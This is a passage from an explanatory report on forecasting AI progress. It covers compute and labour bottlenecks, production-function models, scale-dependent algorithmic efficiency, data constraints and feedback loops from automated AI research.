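Here w is the weight on labour. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log Y = w log L + (1−w) log K, so the growth rate of Y is the weighted average of the growth rates of L and K. With equal weights, a developer that loses half its compute can make up for it by doubling its research staff, and the same is true of every further halving.

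The strictest choice is a minimum:

Y = min(L, K)

The scarcer input sets the pace. Extra researchers contribute nothing if all of them are waiting for chips.

Economists usually work with a formula that includes both, called the CES production function (for constant elasticity of substitution):

Y = (w × L^ρ + (1−w) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, which measures this, is 1 / (1−ρ). As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the product, and as ρ approaches minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. The table shows how Y changes when labour increases and compute stays fixed, with w = 0.5.

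| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Y with 10× labour | Y with 1,000× labour | Y with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (product) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the ceilings in the last column to examine how much a huge supply of automated researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Any value of ρ below zero gives a ceiling, but if ρ is only slightly negative, the ceiling has little effect until labour has grown a great deal. With ten times the labour, ρ = −0.2 gives nearly the same result as the product, but with a thousand times it gives only a third as much. Observing small changes therefore provides little evidence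 about the effects of very large ones.

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes how much faster a program runs when engineers speed up only part of it. Suppose a training procedure has two steps that each use 50 units of compute. If researchers cut the second step's compute by a factor of ten, the total drops from 100 to 55, a gain of 1.8 times. Even cutting it to zero would only double efficiency. If the second step had used 90% of the compute, the maximum gain would be 10 times, and at 99% it would be 100 times.

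Economists who expect AI to raise growth only gradually often rely on the same arithmetic. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links", tasks that improve slowly and that other tasks can't replace, limit the growth explosion some people expect from AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

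Weak links don't rule out an explosion, though. In its literature review, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues that allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In terms of Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup keeps rising because the share of work left to people shrinks.

It's hard to tell from past data which formula is right, because labour and compute have grown together. Suppose staff grow 2.5 times a year and chips 3.3 times, roughly in line with the figures Cunningham and colleagues collected. In the first year, useful research grows by a factor of 2.9 under the product, 2.8 under Amdahl's law and 2.5 under the minimum. No existing measurement of AI research could distinguish these rates. But if the stock of chips had been fixed from the start and only staff had grown, after ten years research would have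 grown about 98-fold under the product, doubled under Amdahl's law and stayed the same under the minimum.

A model can also have the right formula but leave out an important input. Tadepalli treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1, but models only whether AI labour can replace human labour. Shortages of compute for experiments or training could still prevent the acceleration that many of the simulations show.

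### From research effort to the rate of progress

To get a forecast out of this, the forecaster has to convert research effort into *a*. When efficiency grows at a roughly steady rate, that rate is

a = r × growth of research effort

with both growth rates in OOM a year. The multiplier r is the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively set it to 1, since efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They don't know how developers divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, so their figure for research effort is a rough one.

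With r = 1 and effort tripling each year, *a* is 0.48. Suppose governments freeze the supply of chips, so that compute for training runs and experiments stops growing while staff numbers continue to triple each year. In the illustrative case with a gap of 6 OOM, a forecaster who extends the old trend for *a* expects the gap to close in about 13 years. If research effort is the product of staff and experiment compute with equal weights, it grows by a factor of only 1.7 a year, *a* settles at 0.24, and the gap takes about 25 years to close.

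Under the minimum, research effort stops growing. Efficiency still improves, but by a smaller percentage every year. In the simplest version, where each year's work adds the same absolute amount, 13 years of research make algorithms about 15 times as efficient, which is 1.2 of the 6 orders of magnitude.

The three forecasts start from identical past data, and their disagreement comes entirely from how the inputs combine.

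### What several limits do to a forecast

In 2020, abergal suggested that if several processes constrain progress, the forecast should use a broad distribution. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates when that is right.

Suppose ideas, data and compute for experiments each cap how fast efficiency can grow, and the lowest cap sets the rate. The forecaster's best guess for each cap is 0.45 OOM a year, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.2. The three caps are independent.

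Going from one cap to three lowers the average rate from 0.45 to 0.28, because at least one of the three is likely to be low. The standard deviation also falls, from 0.2 to about 0.15. A rate above 0.65 now requires all three caps to be above 0.65, so its probability falls from 16% to 0.4%. The probability of a rate below 0.25 rises from 16% to 40%. Adding constraints has therefore made forecast progress slower and the range of outcomes somewhat narrower, which is the opposite of what the 2020 suggestion seems to imply.

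The result depends on how the caps relate to each other and on whether the forecaster knows how many there are.

| Assumption about the caps | Average rate (OOM a year) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One cap | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Three independent caps | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Three caps with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Three fully correlated caps | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| One to five independent caps, each number equally likely | 0.31 | 0.18 |

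If the caps are fully correlated, three of them have the same effect as one, so the slowdown disappears. If the forecaster doesn't know how many processes matter, the forecast widens again, though not fully, and its average stays low.

Assuming three independent caps instead of one narrows the range of rates but not the range of dates, because a given difference in the rate moves the date further when progress is slow. If physical compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year, one standard deviation either way covers 4.8 to 7.1 years with one cap and 5.8 to 8.2 years with three. If physical compute doesn't grow, the range widens from 9 to 24 years with one cap to 14 to 46 years with three.

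The effect of adding constraints also depends on the shape of the uncertainty about each one. Suppose each process will probably allow 0.5 OOM a year but has a 10% chance of allowing only 0.1. With one such process, the standard deviation of the rate is 0.12. With three, the chance that at least one is tight is 27%, and the standard deviation rises to 0.18. Adding constraints widens the distribution in this case, which may be the more realistic one. A forecaster might think that data or training time probably won't be a serious obstacle but could be a severe one. Abergal's suggestion is therefore correct for constraints that are probably loose but possibly tight, but it doesn't follow from the number of constraints alone.

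The process that limits progress can also change. Suppose compute for experiments currently allows 0.9 OOM a year, and a data shortage would lower the rate to 0.2. The illustrative gap closes in 4 years if the shortage never comes, in 4.9 years if it comes after three years, in 6.6 years if it comes after one, and in 7.5 years if it has already begun. Measurements of past progress would show 0.9 in all but the last case, because they don't reflect limits that haven't been reached yet.

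Cunningham and colleagues expect something similar within the training process itself. AI systems will probably be better at improving some parts of it than others, and the compute costs of the necessary parts add up. Total efficiency A then depends on the efficiencies of two parts as follows:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose AI can improve only the second part, which starts out at 90% of the cost. The first tenfold improvement in that part cuts the total cost of training by a factor of 5.3. A second tenfold improvement cuts it by a further factor of 1.7, and a third by only 1.08. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Extrapolating from progress during the spurt would badly overestimate later progress, unless AI also starts to improve the first part.

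Some parts can also improve only so much. If the code running on the chips already uses half of their capacity, better code can at most double the speed.

### Why limits are not probabilities to multiply

It's easy to confuse this type of model with another one that lists necessary conditions and multiplies their probabilities. A 2023 essay, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. By this it meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The two writers listed ten events and gave each a probability:

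- 60% for inventing suitable algorithms
- 40% for finding a way to make AI learn faster than humans
- 16% for running costs below $25 an hour
- 60% for cheap, capable robots
- 46% for a massive expansion of chip and power production
- 70% for avoiding delays from regulation, 90% from AI itself, 70% from wars, 90% from pandemics and 95% from depressions.

The product of these probabilities is 0.4%. The typical probability is about 58%, which doesn't look especially pessimistic, but it would have to be about 79% for the product to exceed 10%. The paper acknowledges that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give low odds, and considers whether its framework is fair.

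A process that turns out slower than hoped slows progress but doesn't stop it, whereas the failure of a necessary event prevents the outcome entirely. In the three-cap example, the chance that all three caps exceed 0.45 OOM a year is one in eight, but the average rate is still 0.28, more than 60% of the original. In the illustrative case, a missed target delays transformative AI by about a year.

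The main objection to the essay is about dependence among its ten items. A critic argued that most of them make the outcome easier or harder to reach, rather than being separate conditions that can each block it. A war makes AGI harder to build, but not impossible. With excellent algorithms, developers could get by with fewer chips and clumsier robots. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers exceeds its average by requiring each number to exceed its own average. That gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2, because a high number can make up for a low one.

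The writers replied that they had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier events had already happened. Their 70% for wars was the chance of avoiding a war that delays AGI past 2043, a much milder condition than peace. They had also assumed that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, and would have cheaper and more efficient chips. These are fair points, and multiplying conditional probabilities is valid even when the events depend on each other. The critic also withdrew one complaint after seeing that the estimate of running costs did allow for algorithms much better than the brain.

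In practice, though, people find it hard to adjust each probability enough. Suppose there are two equally likely types of world, and each of ten conditions has an 85% chance in a favourable world and a 31% chance in an unfavourable one. Each condition then has a 58% chance overall, and multiplying the ten 58% figures gives 0.4%. The correct answer is about 10%, because all ten conditions have about a 20% chance of holding together in a favourable world and almost none in an unfavourable one. The correct conditional probabilities start at 58% and climb towards 85%, since each success is evidence of a favourable world. A forecaster who leaves them near 58% will be too pessimistic by a factor of more than 20. It is hard to tell from the essay's figures whether it made this error, but its conclusion is very sensitive to it.

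### Whether one input can make up for another

The three-cap calculation assumes that the caps are independent and that only the lowest one matters. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum rejected the idea of independent bottlenecks. If data runs short, researchers can develop algorithms that learn more from the same data, or use compute to produce new data. If better algorithms are hard to find, developers can train larger models instead. On this view, progress depends on something closer to the product of the inputs than to the smallest of them.

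Kim and colleagues tested how good a model they could train on only 200 million tokens of web text if compute were unlimited. The usual approach failed: when they repeated the text many times or made the model much larger, it started to memorise its training data and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They fixed this with much stronger regularisation, meaning a penalty that keeps the network's numbers small and so discourages memorisation. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one. Larger models then did better again, with the loss closely following

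L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Going from 300 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the fitted loss from 3.60 to 3.47. A further tenfold increase lowers it only to 3.43, where it stays however large the model gets. Training many separate models and averaging their predictions brought the limit down further. With the best combination of methods, Kim and colleagues estimated that they could match the standard approach with 5.17 times less data.

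Compute can replace a good deal of data, and much of the benefit doesn't require a large final model. Distilling eight models into a single 300-million-parameter model kept 83% of the improvement. But there is a limit, since the 5.17 figure is an estimate of what these methods would achieve with unlimited compute.

Under the Chinchilla approach, developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, so a fourfold increase in compute requires twice as much data. If compute grows fourfold every year, the 5.17-fold saving in data covers the shortage for about 2.4 years. After that, researchers would have to double data efficiency every year to keep up. They may manage this, but progress would then be limited by how quickly they find new ideas. The experiments used very little data by current standards, and the prediction that the savings persist at larger scales is an extrapolation.

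In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found another, smaller saving by training models on both ordinary text and copies with random tokens hidden. This takes extra compute but makes memorisation harder. Compared with models that already had strong regularisation, the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data, which by the same arithmetic would cover four to five months of growth in demand.

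Xu and colleagues also found evidence against treating data and compute as easy substitutes. The Chinchilla law adds the error from limited data to the error from limited model size, so a shortage of data should raise the error of small and large models equally. In their experiments on models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it raised the error of the larger models more. A formula in which model size and data limit each other, like a softened minimum of the two, fitted the results much better. Scarce data therefore becomes a more serious problem as developers build larger models, even though they can use some of their compute to relieve it.

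Developers can also partly offset other constraints. For example, if training runs can't get any longer, developers can use more chips at once. Without the extra chips, the end of growth in training time would slow the growth of physical compute by 0.15 OOM a year, and the illustrative gap would close in 6.6 years instead of 5.7.

Several constraints also depend on money. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data. During a boom, a developer can hire researchers, buy chips and commission data all at once, and if investors lose interest, it can afford less of all three. This makes the caps positively correlated, so the average rate of progress is higher and its distribution wider than if the caps were independent.

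Forethought questions whether the slowest process limits progress. There may be several routes to much better AI, such as smarter experiments, extrapolation from small ones, or better software around existing models. If only one of them has to work, progress is as fast as the fastest route. With the same three invented distributions as before, the average rate is then 0.62 OOM a year instead of 0.28, with the same standard deviation of 0.15. Both views can be right, because developers can choose between routes while each route still needs several inputs. Having many routes doesn't help much if they all depend on the same scarce input, such as large experiments.

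In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht argues that rapid progress tightens some of the constraints on further progress. Developers have to turn from research groups into large product companies within a few years. Customers running the new systems use chips that researchers could have used, and new factories take years to build. People who lose work to AI press governments to intervene. Leicht doesn't estimate how strong these effects are, and thinks AI could plausibly help relieve the bottlenecks.

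In a forecast, this type of friction would mainly affect the fast end of the distribution. If, for illustration, it removed half of any progress above 0.45 OOM a year, a halving time of 8 months would not change, but a halving time of 2 months would become about 3.2 months. In that faster case, the gap would close in 3.5 years instead of 2.5.

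## Whether efficiency gains depend on the scale of training

The forecasts so far have assumed that an algorithmic improvement saves the same share of compute in every training run. If that share grows with the size of the run, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from using more compute, and *a* will fall when *c* falls. Forecasters then can't estimate *a* and *c* separately and add them.

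Researchers call an improvement scale-dependent if its gain grows with training compute. Suppose the reducible part of the loss is P × C^−α with the old method and Q × C^−β with the new one, where C is compute. Setting the two equal shows how much compute the old method needs to match the new one, and dividing by C gives the efficiency gain:

gain = k × C^(β/α − 1)

Here k is a constant. If α and β are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. With hypothetical exponents of α = 0.05 and β = 0.07, the gain is proportional to C^0.4, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.5.

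### Taking a transformer apart

Most of the evidence comes from Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, who published *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in November 2025. They wanted to know which inventions add up to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred for language models. They took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The modern choices had these advantages:

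- 1.87 times for normalising the network's internal signals before each layer's main computation instead of after it
- 1.87 times for AdamW, the usual procedure for adjusting the parameters, over a simpler one called SGD
- 1.44 times for a newer way of telling the network where each token stands in the text
- 1.17 times for a newer activation function, the simple formula each artificial neuron applies to its input
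- less than 1.05 times for any change in how the size of the adjustments varies during training.

These gains don't multiply. When the researchers put four old components back at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, but multiplying the losses measured for each component separately gives 3.43. They attribute the difference to the way the parts of a design suit each other, so that a single old part reduces efficiency more in a modern network than it did among other old parts.

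They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was the standard design before the transformer. At this small scale, the transformer was 6.28 times as efficient (7.9 times in a later revision). For improvements they did not test, they used published estimates of 2 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 times for better datasets and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 60 times, and the 22,000 is more than 350 times larger than that.

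### Why the gap closes at large scale

To test whether efficiency gains grow with scale, Gundlach's team trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 11.2 million on web text. For each design, they took the runs that reached the lowest loss for their compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the results from 10^16 FLOP upwards. The curves for the modern transformer and the one with older components were almost parallel, so the modern components seem to save the same share of compute at every scale. Choosing AdamW or SGD also made little difference to the slope.

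The LSTM's curve was clearly shallower. The transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.28 times at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach.

The team found a second scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Two years later the Chinchilla study showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach's team assumed that the Chinchilla law is correct and calculated how much compute a developer who followed the older advice would have wasted. The waste is small for modest training runs and grows with scale.

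They then extrapolated everything to the compute of leading models in 2023 and 2025.

| Source of the gain | At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (2023) | At 2 × 10^23 FLOP (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the 2020 advice | 725 | 846 |
| 2020 advice to Chinchilla | 3.7 | nearly 10 |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Total | 6,930 | 21,400 |

Measured in orders of magnitude, the two scale-dependent changes account for 89% of the 2023 total and 91% of the 2025 total. The 2023 total equals an average gain of 2.23 times a year since 2012, and is within a factor of about 3 of the 22,000-fold gain that the team set out to explain. The total triples from 2023 to 2025 even though both columns cover the same inventions, so all of the increase comes from more compute.

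### How the reference algorithm changes the rate

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Suppose the largest training runs use 10^22 FLOP when somebody invents method B, which is 10 times as efficient as method A at that scale. Assume also that B's advantage grows in proportion to compute to the power 0.4, that training runs grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and that nobody invents anything else.

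| Year | Largest training run (FLOP) | Efficiency relative to A | Efficiency relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^22 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 10^25 | 158 | 1 |
| 10 | 10^28 | 2,512 | 1 |

Efficiency grows by a factor of 1.74 every year for a decade when measured against A, but doesn't grow at all when measured against B. Both measurements are correct, but only the one against B shows that the researchers made no progress after year 0.

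*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a real example of how measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to an ordinary transformer.

A forecast should measure efficiency gains against the method that its compute requirement assumes. The illustrative gap of 6 OOM already assumes today's algorithms, which are transformers. A forecaster who adds efficiency gains of 63% a year (0.21 OOM) to compute growth of 0.6 OOM a year gets 7.4 years, but the correct answer for this series of models is 10 years. The shorter estimate is wrong because the forecaster has counted the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM as a reduction in a requirement that already includes it.

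It is unclear how much this problem affects the older regression estimates. Those regressions control for compute but can hardly separate its effect from that of the date, and Ho and colleagues used one set of scaling exponents for all model designs.

### Doubts about the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, but the conclusions are about training runs of 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. In Epoch AI's survey, Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the scale-dependence could itself change at larger scales.

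Ho places the two measured gaps at about 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which implies that the transformer's advantage grows with compute raised to an exponent of 0.42. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of a factor of about 14,000. Because the extrapolation is so long, a small error in the exponent changes this result a lot. An exponent of 0.35 would give 4,000, and 0.49 would give 52,000.

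The LSTM's slope is also less reliable than the transformer's. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but hardly any time on LSTMs. Gundlach's team used only single-layer LSTMs, and found that turning off one standard setting, which earlier LSTMs needed because they had so little training data, lowered one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings could reduce the gap or even change the slope. Results from earlier studies are also mixed. One on speech found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, while one on translation found little difference between several designs, including a hybrid of the two.

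On the other hand, the team may have underestimated scale-dependence elsewhere. They treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute.

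Benchmark evidence is mixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over its sample period, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient. That agrees with the view that compute drove most of the progress. But the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000, so small models improved greatly. This figure includes techniques specific to one developer or one model, and it resembles the catch-up rates that distillation can inflate. Even so, it's hard to reconcile with the idea that small models have progressed slowly, unless most of their progress came from something other than network design.

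*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can't show whether efficiency gains depend on scale, because its main formula assumes that a better training recipe gives the same benefit at every scale. In Epoch AI's survey, Ho notes that statistical estimates tend to make the same assumption, and that there is too little good data for estimates from trend lines to detect scale-dependence reliably.

### Data and the other kinds of progress

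Better data is the main alternative to scale-dependence as an explanation for efficiency gains, but Gundlach's team did no experiments on it. Ho thinks both explanations matter but neither is fully satisfactory. Scale-dependence fits the last year or so poorly because, according to him, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Llama 2, an older model trained on rawer web text, probably still knows more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 or the history of internet spam. Few people care about this knowledge, so developers have stopped using compute on it. Improving the data in this way barely lowers the loss on ordinary web text, which is what Gundlach's team measured, but it can raise benchmark scores a great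 deal.

Steven Byrnes accepts most of the scale-dependence result in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and divides what people call algorithmic progress into five kinds:

- Changes to the learning algorithm itself. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes puts these at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Methods that let models handle long texts without running out of memory. He thinks these are very important but doesn't know how to quantify them.
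- Engineering for a particular set of chips and a particular model size. This could save a factor of 20 over a careless first attempt and perhaps 3 some months later, but it has a ceiling, since no chip can be more than 100% busy.
- Better data, including text written by experts and text generated by larger models.
- Changes he does not count as efficiency, such as training on human feedback, training models to reason at length, and handling images.

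Only some of these kinds of progress can compound for decades. Engineers have to redo their work whenever the chips change, so many people can be working on it without adding to the long-run trend. The estimate for learning algorithms, 30% a year, is roughly what Cotra assumed in 2020. If Byrnes is right, her rate was too low mainly because it also had to cover data and the other kinds of progress.

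The last item on the list is debatable. A small model trained to reason can match a larger one without that training, so the benefit can be expressed as a saving in compute. Ho and Berg at Epoch AI estimate this saving at roughly tenfold for early reasoning models. Byrnes's figure of 30% is therefore too low for forecasting what AI systems can do, even if it is right for the learning algorithm. Gundlach has also stressed that the MIT experiments cover innovations only up to early 2023, which leaves out reinforcement learning and several newer training methods.

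Nobody has measured how these newer gains change with scale. Forethought thinks the gains from reasoning training probably grow with scale, because the training rewards a model's successful attempts and a weak model has too few to learn from. Small models also seem to level off earlier. The gains from data filtering may instead shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper which claims that filtering helps small training runs but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

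### Finding improvements without large runs

Scale can also matter for discovering innovations, not just for using them. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) argued that the most valuable improvements need a lot of compute to find and confirm.

Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago surveyed families of language models and tested some of their components on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three improvements that appear in both small and large models together improved efficiency about 3.5 times. Multi-query attention, which reduces memory use, gave no gain in training at this size. When it appeared in 2019, people tried it mainly on small models with plenty of memory, and it became important only as models grew. Josephson estimated from the literature that the major scale-dependent advances gave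 gains of 10 to 50 times or more, and guessed that they account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

The experiments support the first half of this argument better than the second. The group tested only one model size and relied on the literature to decide which innovations need scale. The transformer, their main example, already had a sixfold advantage in the MIT experiments at 10^15 FLOP, a tiny amount of compute. Researchers could have found this advantage with small experiments, although they would have underestimated it. The Chinchilla correction fits the argument better. Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake cost little before training runs became huge, and because exposing it took a series of expensive runs.

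Tom Davidson of Forethought had objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though the world could do fewer runs near the frontier. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at the leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of top chips, which may be enough to spot an innovation that helps at scale. This is plausible, but it concedes much of Davidson's point, because if mid-sized experiments are enough, a developer whose largest training run stops growing can keep finding such innovations for as long as it has chips for experiments.

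The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. So a developer with limited hardware made large efficiency gains. But according to Josephson, the innovations that helped it most work best at large scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still a lot of compute.

### Davidson's correction

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Davidson argues that scale-dependence inflates the rates of efficiency progress that AI companies calculate for themselves, but probably not by much, since companies are likely to compare each new method with a recent one. The size of this inflation matters for whether automated research could keep speeding up progress with a fixed stock of chips.

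In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using better algorithms. It calculates from the scaling curve of its 2025 algorithms that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

Part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. To remove that part, the company should work out how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the performance of the 2026 algorithms at 10^25 FLOP. In the example they need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gain at a constant scale is a factor of 2.5.

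In orders of magnitude, the gain falls from 0.52 to 0.40, so about a quarter of the measured rate depended on compute growth. That share is far smaller than in the comparison with LSTMs, where the reference was so old that compute had since grown by many orders of magnitude.

More frequent measurement shrinks the bias further. Suppose the improvements arrive evenly over the year and the company compares its methods every three months. Each comparison then covers a quarter of the year's compute growth and a quarter of its new algorithms. The bias in each comparison is a sixteenth of the original, so the four biases add up to a quarter of it. The measured gain for the year would be too high by a factor of about 1.07 instead of 1.33.

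The size of the correction depends on the invented numbers. With these numbers, the new algorithms' advantage grows with compute to the power 0.26. If the advantage from a year's work grew as steeply as the transformer's did over the LSTM, with a power of 0.42, the gain at constant scale would be about 2.1 instead of 2.5. A change that large is rare, so this is closer to a worst case. Davidson is also guessing how companies calculate their rates, which outsiders can't check.

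Davidson's method corrects the measurement, but even with frequent measurements it can't show whether researchers would have found the same ideas without the larger runs. Forethought describes improvements as coming from pools that open as compute grows. If the 2026 algorithms came from a pool that had just opened at 10^25 FLOP, they would show a substantial gain at that scale, but improvements could still run out if compute stayed at that level.

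### What follows when compute growth slows

A forecaster can include scale-dependence by splitting the algorithmic rate in two:

a = a₀ + s × c

The first term, a₀, is the progress that would happen even if training runs stayed the same size. The second is the extra efficiency that comes with each order of magnitude of compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly treats a change in the scaling exponent as equivalent to multiplying one of its growth rates by a constant. That works for a one-off change, but if researchers keep finding methods with steeper slopes, s itself rises over time.

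The table applies this to the illustrative gap of 6 OOM. All rows start from the current rates, c = 0.6 and a = 0.45, and differ only in how much of *a* depends on compute growth.

| Share of *a* that depends on compute growth | Years if c stays at 0.6 | Years if c falls to 0.3 | Years if c falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 8.0 | 13 |
| A quarter, as in Davidson's example | 5.7 | 8.6 | 18 |
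| Half | 5.7 | 9.4 | 27 |
| All | 5.7 | 11.4 | Never |

The disagreement does not change the forecast date if compute keeps growing at its current pace and the forecaster measured *a* against a recent method. It changes the date somewhat if compute growth halves, and a great deal if growth stops.

Forethought's reading of the MIT results corresponds roughly to the third row. With training compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have grown 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. (The MIT paper's text gives a gain of only 20-fold at that scale, which is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold gain it measured at a smaller scale.) Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers.

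The figure of 155 also depends on the level at which compute was frozen. A developer that had been stuck at 2 × 10^23 FLOP since 2017 would have received the full 21,400-fold gain from the same inventions. The gain under a future freeze at, say, 10^27 FLOP would depend mainly on how many good ideas remain undiscovered at that scale, and past progress provides little evidence about that. Forethought therefore thinks that scale-dependence could raise or lower a forecast for constant compute.

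Cunningham and colleagues give another reason not to read the last row as a prediction. In their most extreme model, better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, so progress stops soon after compute stops growing. But developers may have produced algorithms that suit large runs because they expected their runs to grow. If they faced a long-term limit on compute, they might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. This would raise a₀ after the slowdown, so the lower rows of the table are probably too pessimistic. Nobody knows how quickly researchers could change direction, or how much improvement they would find.

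If efficiency gains depend on scale, a government cap on the size of training runs is more effective, because algorithmic progress would erode it more slowly. But holding back algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing is also harder. Forethought gives the example of a world where nobody had discovered the transformer. By 2026, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so somebody would be bound to notice the advantage.

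### The data that would settle it

In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss why the data that would settle this question is held inside AI companies, and the case for making it public. Davidson asks only that a company report how its newest algorithms perform at last year's scale, alongside the scaling curve of last year's algorithms. Developers that use smaller training runs to plan large ones may already have most of what this requires.

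A single comparison would give the share of one year's gain that depended on compute growth. To estimate a₀ over a longer period, a company would have to publish each year the best result its methods achieve with a fixed budget, such as 10^24 FLOP. It would also have to report the scale at which its researchers first saw each major improvement work, since otherwise nobody could tell whether they would have found it without the larger runs. Ho would add experiments like the MIT ones at much larger scales, and separate estimates for training after pretraining.

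Results on data and reasoning training would probably be the most informative, because these are the most likely sources of recent progress and nobody outside the companies knows how the gains from them change with scale. If those gains are nearly as large at last year's scale as at this year's, the top two rows of the table apply, and a chip shortage would delay the forecast date by much less than the LSTM comparison suggests.

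## Whether AI research labour can make up for limited computing power

If AI systems take over most of AI research, labour will no longer be scarce, because a company can add a researcher for the cost of running another copy. Forethought estimated in 2025 that a company with enough chips to train a frontier model could afterwards use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected the number to reach millions within a few years. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each copy needs, so the same chips can run more copies.

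The supply of chips for experiments grows much more slowly than the number of AI researchers. If the researchers can make up for that with better ideas and better-chosen experiments, each gain in efficiency helps produce the next, and the rate of efficiency progress, *a*, keeps rising. If they can't, the extra researchers wait for chips, and *a* stays near the rate that the chip supply allows.

### The feedback model

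Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the feedback with a simplified model in their Forethought analysis. Identical AI researchers write papers that reduce the computing power needed to run each researcher. At first there is one researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers.

Later doublings take more papers because researchers find the easy improvements first. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which two researchers write in 3 months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If this pattern continued without limit, efficiency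 would become infinite after 8 months.

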